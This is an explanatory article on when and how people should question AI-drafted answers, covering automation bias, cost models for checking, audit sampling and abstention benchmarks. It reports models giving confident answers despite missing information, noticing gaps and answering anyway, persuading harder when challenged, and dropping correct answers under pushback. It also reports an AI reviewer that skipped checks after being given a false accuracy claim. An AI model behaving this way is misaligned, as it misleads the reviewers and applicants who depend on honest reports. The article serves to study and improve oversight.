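# When to question an AI answer: recognising uncertainty, missing or conflicting information, and unfamiliar cases

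## What it means to question an AI answer

Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are computer systems that produce text in reply to a written request. Organisations use them to summarise medical notes, answer questions about rules and draft decisions. In much of this work, a person called the reviewer reads the AI answer and must accept, question, change or reject it before anyone acts on it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes clinicians as moving into this role. They used to write the diagnosis or the patient message themselves, and now they increasingly review drafts written by an AI tool.

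The arrangement works only if reviewers notice wrong drafts, and often they don't. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warned that simply including a person in an automated process is unlikely to prevent wrong or harmful outcomes.

Questioning an answer means treating it as possibly wrong and acting on that possibility, which is different from distrusting AI in general. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, which is what a person does with a particular piece of advice. For example, an officer can have a low opinion of the software and still sign every draft it produces.

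In an invented case, an AI system drafts a decision on an application for housing benefit. The household has three members and a monthly income of $1,850, the income limit is $2,000, and the draft's conclusion is "eligible". The prose is clear and the conclusion follows from the two figures. A benefits officer has the draft and the file, and must decide whether to sign.

### Suspecting, verifying, deciding

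The officer's task has three steps, and each can fail even when the other two are done well. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, call these steps skepticism, verification and reliance. Skepticism is recognising that an answer may be inaccurate or may need a check. Verification is checking it against something independent, such as a source document, a calculation or a measurement. Reliance concerns whether the answer affects the decision, so a reviewer's last step is to let the result of the check affect that decision. Blanchard and colleagues were writing about chatbots that organisations offer to customers, patients and employees, but the same steps apply to a reviewer.

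People may never suspect that an AI answer is wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about small visual details in films and always let them decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI advice was nearly always wrong. In one experiment with 310 participants, people without AI declined 44 percent of the time, and people who could consult it declined 3 percent of the time. In another, people with access to AI gave fewer correct answers than people without it (10 percent against 28 percent), yet their average confidence was higher (75.9 against 29.6).

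In the version closest to a reviewer's position, the advice appeared on the screen unasked, as a draft does. The rate of declining to answer fell from 35 percent to 1 percent, and when participants gained or lost ten cents on each answer, it still fell from 39 percent to 7 percent. The questions were about films, and participants had nothing to check the answers against, so the numbers won't carry over to a benefits office. But seeing an answer probably makes people there, too, less likely to ask whether they know enough to give one. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises similar findings from Shaw and Nave's experiments with 1,372 participants, in which faulty AI advice lowered accuracy on reasoning problems, while consulting the AI raised confidence.

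People can also doubt an answer, check it, and still fail to verify it, which is why Blanchard and colleagues distinguish attempted from successful verification. Suppose the officer feels uneasy about the housing draft, redoes the comparison, and finds that $1,850 is indeed less than $2,000. This confirms the arithmetic but not whether either figure is right, though it may well feel like a completed check.

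Asking the same model whether it is sure has a similar weakness, because whether it defends or changes its answer doesn't show if the answer was right. *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (Axios, May 2026) describes a Harvard study in which a model responded with more persuasion the harder consultants challenged its output. By contrast, *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, cites work in which models apologised for correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones.

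Finally, a person may doubt an AI answer but accept it anyway. Blanchard and colleagues review a study of 77 participants in which one habit of people who relied too heavily on a model was accepting misinformation despite hesitating over it. Circumstances can also prevent a reviewer from acting on a doubt. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight, treats monitoring a system and intervening in it as separate processes with separate preconditions. To notice a problem, an overseer needs the relevant cues (observable signs that change the probability of an error) and has to detect and interpret them correctly. To act on the problem, the overseer needs authority, skill and willingness, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. For example, if an officer finds an error but has no power to hold the file, the wrong decision still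 goes out.

A person can also reject an answer on a hunch, without checking it. If the housing draft is right and someone rejects it this way, a household loses money it was entitled to.

Researchers have limited evidence about which step fails most often. Of the 18 studies that Blanchard and colleagues tabulate, all examine reliance, six examine verification and only two examine skepticism. So when participants in an experiment follow wrong advice, researchers usually can't tell whether the participants never doubted it, checked it badly, or doubted it and followed it anyway. These failures need different remedies. A better warning, for example, doesn't help an officer who already doubted the advice but had nothing to check it against.

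### Four reasons for doubt

Doubt is more useful when the reviewer can say what it is about. Four situations call for it, and they need different responses.

**The model lacks knowledge.** Someone could look the fact up, but the model did not learn it or does not reproduce it reliably. The film questions tested this. Marcoccia and colleagues picked details too minor to have much written about them online, such as the vehicle a character named Monica drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. The model in their experiments, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got the other questions right, but all three failed on Monica's vehicle. Gaps in knowledge therefore differ between models and tend to shrink in better ones, so the mistakes a reviewer remembers from last year are an unreliable guide.

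**The outcome is unpredictable.** Nobody can look up whether the household's income will still be under the limit a year from now, because it depends on overtime, illness and employers' future decisions. The best answer is a probability or a range. Nobody could know enough to justify a flat "yes", even if it turns out to be true.

**The information is missing or conflicting.** A definite answer may exist, but the material given to the model does not determine it. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SNAP, the US food assistance programme. A senior client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, but a client who is neither a senior nor legally disabled cannot. If the file omits the client's age and disability status, the question of whether they can deduct the cost is underspecified, meaning that the information supplied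 does not determine a single correct answer. Conflicting information has the same effect. If two documents give different values, the answer depends on which value is correct. A more capable model can point out the gap, but it cannot supply a document it was not given.

**The case is unfamiliar.** A case can differ from those developers used to train or test the system in ways that may affect its accuracy, even when the file is complete and the rule is well known. This is called an out-of-distribution case. For example, an office might have tested its system on people with monthly wages and then receive an application from someone whose whole income arrives in two payments a year. The answer may still be right, but the reviewer can no longer use the system's past record as a reason to believe it.

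More than one of these problems can apply to the same file, and a reviewer can't always tell them apart at a glance. It is still worth trying, because the type of problem determines whether to look up a rule, ask the applicant for a document, state a range or pass the case to a specialist.

A language model can produce a fluent answer in all four situations because of how it generates text. Based on the text so far, it assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next, selects one, adds it and repeats. Those probabilities reflect how similar text tends to continue, not whether a payslip exists. When a fact is absent from its training, the model can supply a typical one instead, such as a common colour for a team's uniform. It can answer a question about the future in the wording of a forecast. It can also fill a gap in the file with the usual assumption, without mentioning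 the gap, or give an unusual case the answer that fits the most similar ordinary one.

Dan Klein, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Axios that AI models are "plausibility engines". He added that developers optimise for speed, helpfulness and user satisfaction, which are not the same as truth. Developers can also train models to abstain, by declining to give a definite answer or asking for more information, but Marcoccia and colleagues describe models as notoriously reluctant to admit uncertainty. Models carry some usable information about their own uncertainty, but their wording may not reflect it. Blanchard and colleagues point out that correct and fabricated answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent.

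### What a review can get right or wrong

An answer is either correct or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or questions it as wrong. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer questions the answer | Reviewer accepts the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **AI answer is wrong** | Error caught | Error missed |
| **AI answer is correct** | False alarm | Correct answer accepted |

The grid comes from signal detection theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI, with inaccurate and unfair outputs as the signal. Some researchers reverse this. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) defines a "hit" as accepting correct advice and a "false alarm" as accepting incorrect advice, so it helps to check which convention each paper uses before comparing rates.

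Suppose 10 of 100 drafts are wrong. An officer who signs them all is right 90 times but catches no errors, while one who questions them all catches all 10 errors but raises 90 false alarms. Neither can tell a good draft from a bad one; they differ only in how readily they object. A reviewer who becomes more suspicious of every draft will tend to catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. Catching more errors without raising more false alarms takes better discrimination, which is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

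A false alarm is also more likely to be corrected than a missed error. Verification can clear a false alarm, though this takes time and may mean a delay for the applicant. A false alarm leads to a wrong decision only if the reviewer then overrides the AI, replacing its answer with their own. Once a reviewer has missed an error, there is usually no later chance to correct it.

Gosciak and colleagues measured how correct and wrong chatbot suggestions affected the accuracy of 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles, between May and July 2025. These caseworkers advise clients and do not decide eligibility. Each answered 45 difficult questions about SNAP, either alone or with a chatbot suggestion. The researchers wrote the suggestions in advance to control how often they were wrong. On the questions that appeared with wrong suggestions for at least some participants, caseworkers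 working alone scored 38 percent. A correct suggestion raised that to 73 percent, and a wrong one cut it by 18 percentage points. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where accuracy fell by about two-thirds, so many caseworkers gave up an answer they would have got right unaided.

Caseworkers also left good advice unused, scoring only 65 percent on hard questions even with a chatbot that was always correct. The correlation between their chatbot's actual accuracy and how accurate they thought it was came to 0.04, practically zero. They reported following its suggestions roughly 70 percent of the time, and there was no sign that they agreed more with the better chatbots. That looks much more like a fixed habit of agreeing than like telling good suggestions from bad ones. However, the researchers had asked participants not to consult outside sources, so the experiment can't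 show how well they would do with a policy manual open.

The goal is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI answers when they are right and not accepting them when they are wrong. Accepting wrong answers is over-reliance, and rejecting right ones is under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis explain why appropriate reliance is harder to measure than to define. If a person already held the right view and the AI agreed, a correct final decision doesn't show whether that person can spot a bad answer. Some researchers therefore count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people decided before seeing the AI's advice. The housing officer sees the draft from the start and has no first opinion on record, so it is harder to tell afterwards whether the officer judged the case or just agreed.

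Passi and colleagues describe an alternative standard, from Fok and Weld, that judges people by their strategy rather than the result. If a system is right 99.999 percent of the time and an unsure person is right 60 percent of the time, it is sensible for the person to accept the system's answer, even on the rare occasion when it is wrong. This seems a fair way to judge an individual reviewer. An organisation still has to count the missed error, because it harms the applicant however sensible the reviewer's decision was.

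### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it. AHRQ distinguishes it from automation complacency, which is poor monitoring of a system, especially one that seldom fails. A complacent officer doesn't open the file, while one with automation bias may open it, see a figure that doesn't match the draft, and accept the draft anyway.

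*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested how AI suggestions affect radiologists' ratings of mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting how suspicious a breast image looks. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with a suggested rating beside them. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 percent for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3 and 45.5 percent for very experienced readers. Expertise helped a good deal, but even the most expert group misrated more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion, although the evidence against it was visible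 in the image.

Part of the drop may reflect help from the right suggestions rather than harm from the wrong ones, because the study compared the two. Gosciak and colleagues' experiment isolates the harm better because it included a group that received no suggestions. The radiologists' AI was also simulated, and it was wrong in 30 percent of the later readings. A tool in routine use would presumably err less often. Radiologists would then have fewer wrong suggestions to follow, but they might also be worse at catching each one if AHRQ is right that vigilance declines as systems become more reliable.

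## Deciding in advance how closely to check

A reviewer who reads a draft before deciding how closely to check it can be influenced by its fluency. An office can reduce this influence by setting the amount of review in advance for each kind of case. To do so, it has to know how long an error takes to find, how much harm a missed error does, and the base error rate, which is the share of the system's answers that are wrong on that kind of case, before anyone considers a cue.

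Manufacturers face the same decision about incoming parts. Baudin (2017) describes a rule that W. Edwards Deming, a writer on industrial quality, published in 1986. The manufacturer divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. If the share of defective parts is higher than the result, the manufacturer inspects every part, and otherwise inspects none. If an inspection costs $1 and a defect costs $100, the threshold is 1 percent. The rule assumes that each inspection is a single act with a fixed cost, but a reviewer checking an AI draft against a file can stop after two minutes or continue for twenty, and may miss an error either way.

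### When checking pays

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model that includes the length of the check and measures all losses in minutes. A draft contains an error with probability q, and the reviewer needs k minutes on average to find it. Repairing it takes R minutes, and missing it loses c minutes later, often for someone else.

In the model, an error the reviewer hasn't yet found is equally likely to turn up in each further minute of checking. The chance that the reviewer still hasn't found it after V minutes is then e^(−V/k). Lijo takes this formula from B. O. Koopman's 1946 report for the US Navy on searching. If k is 5 minutes, a reviewer will still have missed 37 percent of errors after five minutes and 14 percent after ten.

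The threshold follows from the value of the first moments of checking. They turn up an error at a rate of q/k per minute, because the error has to be there (probability q) and the reviewer has to find it (a chance of 1/k per minute). Each error found saves c − R minutes, since the office pays for a repair instead of the later damage. A minute of checking therefore saves q(c − R)/k minutes at the start, and it is worth spending if that is more than one minute. This is the case when:

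q > k / (c − R)

In Lijo's example, checking a draft for errors takes 5 minutes, repairing an error takes 10, and dealing with the consequences of missing one takes 600. Catching an error therefore saves 590 minutes, so checking saves time on average if more than 5/590 of drafts, or about 0.85 percent, are wrong.

As the check goes on, each further minute is worth less, because an error would probably have turned up by then. After V minutes, the saving has shrunk to q(c − R)/k × e^(−V/k) per minute. The reviewer should stop when this equals one, which gives the best checking time:

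V = k × ln(q / threshold)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. With the same costs, the formula gives these results:

| Base error rate | Best checking time | Share of drafts that still go out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | none | 0.5% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |

Surprisingly, as the last column shows, a reviewer who follows the formula lets the same share of errors through however good the system is, as long as its error rate is above the threshold. This is because the reviewer spends less time checking a better system. A more accurate system therefore saves the office time, but it doesn't reduce the share of errors that get through until its error rate drops below the threshold. Making errors easier to find does reduce that share. If each figure in the housing draft came with a link to the payslip behind it, and k fell from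 5 minutes to 2, the threshold would fall to 0.34 percent.

An office will rarely know the error rate, q, exactly, and it is safer to guess too high than too low. Lijo calculates that a reviewer who believes the rate is a tenth of its true value loses up to 33.5 minutes per draft once the extra missed errors are counted, while one who believes it is ten times its true value loses about 7 minutes.

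The harm from a missed error, c, is the hardest number to supply. A wrong "eligible" in the housing case might lead to an appeal, a demand for repayment and hardship for the household, and there is no obvious way to convert hardship into minutes. Lijo leaves the value to the user.

It also matters whose time a missed error takes. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers who choose how much to check according to their own costs, which differ from their employer's. Suppose a missed error takes 600 minutes of the office's time but only 60 of the officer's, because the officer never sees the appeal. The officer's threshold is then 5/50, or 10 percent, so it is rational for the officer to sign unchecked drafts that are wrong 8 percent of the time. The paper also shows mathematically that a small difference in a worker's ability to find errors can change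 the worker's best choice from checking to not checking. Checking may therefore stop without a gradual decline to warn the manager.

### How a cue changes the decision

The base error rate is an average across all drafts of a kind. A cue about a particular draft can raise or lower its estimated chance of error enough to cross the threshold for close checking.

Suppose the base error rate is 0.5 percent, so the office would normally leave these drafts unchecked. A cue appears in 44 percent of wrong drafts and 10 percent of right ones. These two rates come from *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), a study of experts reviewing AI scores for teaching videos. They are only illustrative here, and a benefits office would have to measure its own.

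Of 10,000 drafts, 50 are wrong and 9,950 are right. The cue appears in 22 of the wrong drafts and 995 of the right ones. A draft with the cue is therefore wrong in 22 cases out of 1,017, or about 2.2 percent. This is Bayes' rule, which combines a starting probability with new evidence:

P(wrong, given the cue) = (0.005 × 0.44) / (0.005 × 0.44 + 0.995 × 0.10) ≈ 0.022

That is above the 0.85 percent threshold, and the formula gives about 4.7 minutes of checking. Among the 8,983 drafts without the cue, 28 are wrong, an error probability of about 0.3 percent, so the office doesn't check them.

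About 98 percent of the drafts with the cue are right. They are still worth checking, because one missed error costs as much as more than a hundred checks, but an officer who found only one error in fifty drafts might decide that the cue was useless. Cues for rare errors usually produce many false alarms. *Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested how well AI models found misconceptions behind students' correct answers. Only 1.6 percent of the answers hid a misconception, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, raised about 4.3 false alarms for each one it found. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that look for invented citations, reports the same problem and concludes that a tool's usefulness depends mostly on how seldom it flags genuine entries. In the benefits example, if the cue appeared in 5 percent of right drafts instead of 10 percent, the chance that a flagged draft was wrong would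 nearly double, to 4.2 percent.

The gain from this cue is modest. A 4.7-minute check finds about 61 percent of the errors in flagged drafts, or 13 of the original 50. The office spends about 80 hours on these checks and avoids roughly 130 hours of later trouble. It still sends out the other 37 wrong decisions. If the office finds that unacceptable, it has probably set c too low.

When errors are common, a cue affects how long to check an answer, but not whether to check it. At a base error rate of 10 percent, it would be worth checking for about 18 minutes with the same cue and about 10 minutes without it.

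### A test on an AI reviewer

Lijo tested some of the model's predictions by having an AI system, Claude Sonnet 5.5, check short financial briefs. Each brief gave the revenue, net income and operating margin of three companies. The companies had filed their accounts after the developers collected the AI's training data, so the AI couldn't already know the answers. Each brief was either correct or contained one wrong figure that Lijo had planted, such as a number from an earlier period.

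The reviewer could look up the nine lines of a company's accounts one at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine lines therefore counted as 27 minutes, which was worthwhile if more than 4.5 percent of briefs were wrong (27/600).

In one part of the experiment, Lijo fixed the number of lookups and gave the reviewer 25 wrong briefs at each level. The reviewer caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32 percent with one, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. The early lookups helped most, as in the model. But nine lookups completed the search, whereas in the model some chance of a miss always remains.

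In another part, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. The reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but 96 percent of reviews used either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2 percent, three-quarters of reviews used none, and at 10 percent or higher, every review used all nine. These results support the formula's prediction that checking increases with the error rate, but not that it increases gradually.

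Lijo then told the reviewer in its instructions that 3 percent of a set of 40 briefs were wrong, when the true rate was 30 percent. The reviewer made no lookups on 29 of the briefs and passed 22.5 percent of the 40 with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, it checked every brief to some extent and passed none with a wrong figure. By the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but added 135 minutes in missed errors.

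The reviewer still recognised errors as well as before. It corrected the brief whenever it looked up a line that exposed the wrong figure, but errors got through because it often didn't look. Lijo also added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, and 17.5 percent of briefs still passed with a wrong figure. In 26 of the 40 reviews with this instruction, the reviewer described the 3 percent figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

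A supplier's accuracy claim could plausibly affect human reviewers in the same way, but this experiment can't show that it does, because it had no human subjects and tested one AI reviewer whose instructions stated its costs. Lijo is the sole author, prepared the paper with substantial help from Claude, and tested only Claude models. Consultants using GPT-4 on a task it handled badly were also faster and more often wrong, but Lijo accepts that too much trust is only one possible explanation.

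The closest evidence from people is about when to check an AI's work, not how long to spend checking one draft. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) asked 48 people to supervise AI agents through tasks with many steps and repair their mistakes, and used a model of expected time to choose when to pause for a check. People finished 13.54 percent sooner with these pauses than when they checked only at the end, and 39 of the 48 preferred the pauses. This supports using expected time to plan checks.

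### Where the formula breaks down

The exact formulas assume that an error is equally likely to turn up in every minute. Lijo tried two other patterns, in which errors become either harder or easier to find as the check goes on. In both, the logarithmic formula for checking time failed, and the share of missed errors no longer stayed constant. But a reviewer who trusted the system too much still never took longer and never missed fewer errors. The 4.7 minutes is therefore only a rough guide, but the advice to check more when errors are more likely is much safer to rely on.

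Some errors can't be found in the file. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates the review of US food assistance cases before payment, and assumes that AI cannot detect income from a job the applicant never disclosed. An officer who has only the file can't detect it either. After a certain point, reading the file more closely doesn't help, and the officer has to ask the applicant or consult another record.

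The time needed to find an error also depends on whether the reviewer knows where to look. Chohlas-Wood assumes that ten minutes spent searching one part of a case has a 50 percent chance of correcting its errors, while five minutes spent on a specific discrepancy flagged by AI has an 80 percent chance. In Lijo's model, those figures give k values of about 14 and 3 minutes. With the same repair and error costs as before, the thresholds are 2.4 percent and 0.5 percent. A draft with a 1 percent chance of error would then be worth checking if something pointed to the doubtful figure, but not if the officer had to search for it. Nobody has yet tested either success rate on real cases.

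A more accurate system may also make its remaining errors harder to find. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites evidence that human inspectors miss rare targets disproportionately often, and argues that checking very accurate output can therefore take more effort. In Lijo's model, k stays the same however rare errors become. If k doubled to 10 minutes, the threshold would rise to 1.7 percent and the flagged draft in the benefits example would get only 2.4 minutes of checking. Checking time would fall because people had become worse at finding errors, which is a reason to make errors easier to find rather than just accept the new threshold.

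### Estimating the error rate from a sample

The calculation also needs a base error rate, which an office often doesn't have. Measured rates vary widely. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors found factual errors in 5 of 3,617 messages drafted by an AI tutor, or about 0.1 percent. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), independent reviewers judged 10.67 percent of 3,851 AI evaluations incorrect. With the costs in Lijo's example, the AI tutor's messages would need no checking and the grades would need nearly 13 minutes of checking each.

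Error rates also differ within a single system, and an average can hide this. *SynthAVE* (2026) groups AI-generated product labels by the level of agreement in an automated validation step. The estimated error rate was 9.5 percent overall, but 0 percent for labels with unanimous agreement, 4.0 percent for those with mixed agreement and 66.8 percent for those with disagreement. A checker who relied on the average would spend 12 minutes on every label, which is too long for most labels and too short for those with disagreement.

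Error patterns also vary among benefit cases. The Better Government Lab's *Reducing SNAP Error Rates* (2026) analyses official reviews of food assistance cases from 2017 to 2023. Households at or near the maximum benefit had more errors large enough to count. Self-employed people often had small errors, but fewer large ones than people with ordinary jobs. These errors were in agencies' decisions, not AI drafts, so they suggest which groups to measure separately but can't be used as error rates for AI drafts.

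To estimate the error rate for one kind of case, the office takes a random sample of drafts, independently establishes the right answer to each, and divides the number of wrong drafts by the number sampled. The sample has to be random because the errors reviewers catch in ordinary work come mostly from drafts that looked suspicious, and exclude every error the reviewers missed.

The US food assistance programme measures its errors this way. States draw a random sample of approved cases each month, and FRAC (2026) reports that auditors spend far more time on each case than frontline staff do. The auditors often use data that wasn't available during routine processing, and a federal agency re-reviews some of the cases. An audit of AI drafts needs the same depth, because a second quick reading would repeat the mistakes of the first. The auditor should also work without seeing the AI's answer,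 as the human reviewer did in the 1,000-record audit in *Governance by Evidence* (2025). Otherwise automation bias could make the system look better than it is.

If the office samples some groups more heavily than others, it has to correct for that in the overall error rate. Suppose 80 percent of applicants have monthly wages and 20 percent have irregular income, and the office audits 100 drafts from each group. It finds 1 error in the monthly-wage drafts and 10 in the irregular-income drafts. Pooling the two samples gives an error rate of 5.5 percent. Weighting each group by its share of applicants gives 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10%, or 2.8 percent.

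Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of weighted estimate in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, using exam-style questions of which GPT-5.5 had answered 80.54 percent correctly. With 200 checked answers, the estimates were typically off by about 2.5 percentage points when the checks were divided in proportion to each group's size, and by about 4.6 points when every group got the same number. Dividing checks in proportion to size therefore gives a better estimate of the overall rate, but an office that wants to set a separate level of review for a small group still needs enough checks from that group.

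Showing that drafts need no checking takes a larger sample than most people would expect. If a share q of drafts is wrong, the chance that n random drafts are all correct is (1 − q)^n. At an error rate of 0.85 percent, that chance falls to 5 percent at n = 352. Lijo's rule therefore requires 352 audited drafts of the same kind, all correct, before an office can stop checking with 95 percent confidence that the error rate is below 0.85 percent. If the audit finds one error, the office needs about 560 drafts in total.

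A good system will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5 percent, as in the example with the cue, a sample of 352 drafts contains 1.8 errors on average and has only a 17 percent chance of containing none. Conversely, the estimate of 0 percent errors for the unanimous group in *SynthAVE* doesn't justify leaving that group unchecked. The mixed group accounted for 300 of the 400 audited labels, so at most 100 came from the unanimous group, and 100 correct labels can only establish that the error rate is below about 3 percent.

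The office must also fix the size of the audit in advance. If it checks the results as they come in and stops when they look favourable, the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) uses a confidence sequence, a method designed for this problem, which lets auditors recalculate the range of possible error rates after every record.

Using a second AI to do the audit rarely reduces the human work, because people still have to measure how often the AI judge accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. A judge that accepts nearly everything can seem accurate. Choi and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 was right 84 percent of the time when judging GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it would have required about four times as many human checks as auditing the answers directly. Of the 56 model pairings they tested on those questions, only six reduced the number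 of human checks, even under idealised conditions. On a second set of questions that included images, none did.

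## Finding out whether information is missing

An answer can follow perfectly from the facts it mentions and still be wrong because it leaves one out. Rereading it is a poor way to find this kind of error, because the reader's attention stays on the facts that are there. Before rereading, the reviewer needs to use the rule to list every fact that could change the answer, look for each one in the file, and mark any that the answer assumes.

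### The housing case

The housing rule compares a household's monthly income with a limit that depends on how many people live there. The officer's list therefore has three entries:

| Fact | What the file shows | What would reverse "eligible" |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | A payslip for $1,850 | Income above $2,000 |
| Limit for three people | $2,000 in the current table | A limit below $1,850 |
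| Number of people | Three names on the application form, but nothing to show that the third person still lives there | Only two people, for whom the limit is $1,600 |

If the third person has moved out, the household is $250 over the limit and isn't eligible. This assumes that the third person earned none of the $1,850, which also needs checking. The draft's arithmetic is right and both its figures are in the file, so an officer who checked only those figures would sign it.

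The last column of the table shows which gaps matter. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a question as answerable if the context supports exactly one answer. Here the context supports two, "eligible" and "not eligible". If the limit for two people were $1,900, the officer still wouldn't know who lived there, but wouldn't need to ask, because the answer would be "eligible" either way. The reviewer can test whether a missing fact matters by trying its plausible values and seeing whether the answer changes. Until someone establishes who lives in the household, the officer can say only that it is eligible with three people and not with two.

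The people who supply the facts often don't know which ones matter. An applicant who has never seen the table of limits has no particular reason to report that a grown-up son has moved out. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, collect evidence on people who go to court without a lawyer. In a survey of US federal courts, chief judges and clerks named missing material information as a recurring problem in these people's submissions. In an experiment with a mock online court, laypeople reported legally relevant details less effectively than lawyers given the same facts.

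Lou and Shin argue that legal tests of AI hide this problem because experts have already selected and ordered the facts in the questions. A supplier's accuracy figure could have the same weakness if it comes from tidy cases. It would measure how well the system applies a rule, but it would be weak evidence of how well the system handles files with missing information.

### Kinds of gap

An omitted fact is only one reason why a definite answer may be unjustified. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a large set of tests from researchers at Meta, distinguish six, which a benefits office might meet in these forms:

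| Problem | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted fact | Nothing shows whether the third person still lives there | Ask the applicant or consult another record |
| Ambiguous request | "Check the income" could refer to last month or the whole year | Ask whoever made the request |
| False premise | A request to calculate the repayment of an overpayment that never happened | Correct the request |
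| Outdated information | The draft uses last year's income limit | Look up the current limit |
| Answer unknown to anyone | Whether the income will still be under the limit in a year | Give a probability or a range |
| Subjective question | Whether an applicant's excuse for a late form is good enough | Leave the judgement to the person responsible for it |

The reviewer can tell an omitted fact from a question nobody can answer by asking whether any further document would settle the matter. For example, a record of who lives at the address would settle the household's size. If the request is ambiguous, only the colleague who asked for the check can clarify it, because the applicant can say who lives in the flat but not which period the colleague meant.

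False premises are easy to miss because reviewers normally compare an answer with the request, and here the request itself is wrong. The draft may calculate the repayment correctly from a false premise. Lou and Shin expect this to be a particular danger for people without a lawyer, since a model may base its answer on their mistaken idea of the law.

Outdated information is even harder to notice because an old limit looks just like a current one, so the reviewer has to check its date. More accurate models are not necessarily safer here. Kirichenko and colleagues found that, on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training, models that gave more correct answers tended to abstain less.

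Records that disagree are a separate problem.

### Why a model's silence is weak evidence

An officer might reasonably expect the system to object if a decisive fact were missing. *AbstentionBench* tests that expectation. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions, including complete questions and ones that a model should decline to answer. The researchers made some of the incomplete questions by deleting everything before the final question in mathematics and science problems.

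Another AI model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, then classified each response as an abstention or not. Abstentions included admitting ignorance, asking for clarification and pointing out a flaw in the question. The classifications matched human labels on 88 percent of a sample. The main score was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the tested model abstained.

Scores ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Model size made little difference, as a version of Llama with 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored only slightly better than one with 8 billion. The 20 models tested included GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

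Kirichenko and colleagues also compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the ordinary models they were based on. Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24 percent on average, even though it improved accuracy on questions that had answers. The researchers suspect that rewarding correct final answers during training makes a model more likely to give a definite answer to everything.

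That conclusion rests on only two models, but a later study found a similar pattern in six other pairs of models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026), abstention lagged further behind ordinary accuracy in the reasoning versions than in the versions without reasoning training.

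A model that answers despite missing information may have overlooked the gap, or it may have mentioned the gap in its reasoning and answered anyway. Gu and colleagues distinguished these cases using mathematics problems with a premise removed and four *AbstentionBench* datasets. They used one AI judgement to record whether a response recognised that something was missing, and another to record whether the final answer abstained. Each judgement agreed with human annotators on about 96 percent of 300 responses.

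In the first comparison, the open and closed models abstained on only 18.6 to 41.4 percent of underspecified questions. The full analysis then covered two open models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B detected that information was missing in 45.3 percent of cases and abstained in 18.6 percent. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking detected this in 52.9 percent and abstained in 21.1 percent.

The researchers next trained both models with rewards for abstaining on incomplete questions. This helped a good deal, but both models still noticed missing information more often than they abstained. DeepSeek noticed it in 64.7 percent of incomplete questions and abstained on 52.7 percent. According to the paper's text, Qwen noticed it in 77.8 percent and abstained on 63.6 percent, but the results tables give 69.4 percent for noticing, so the size of Qwen's gap is uncertain.

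Before training, when DeepSeek gave a definite answer to an underspecified question, its reasoning had mentioned the gap about a third of the time. For Qwen, the figure was about 40 percent. A reviewer could have found the gap in those cases by reading the reasoning, but would have needed a separate list of facts to find it in the others.

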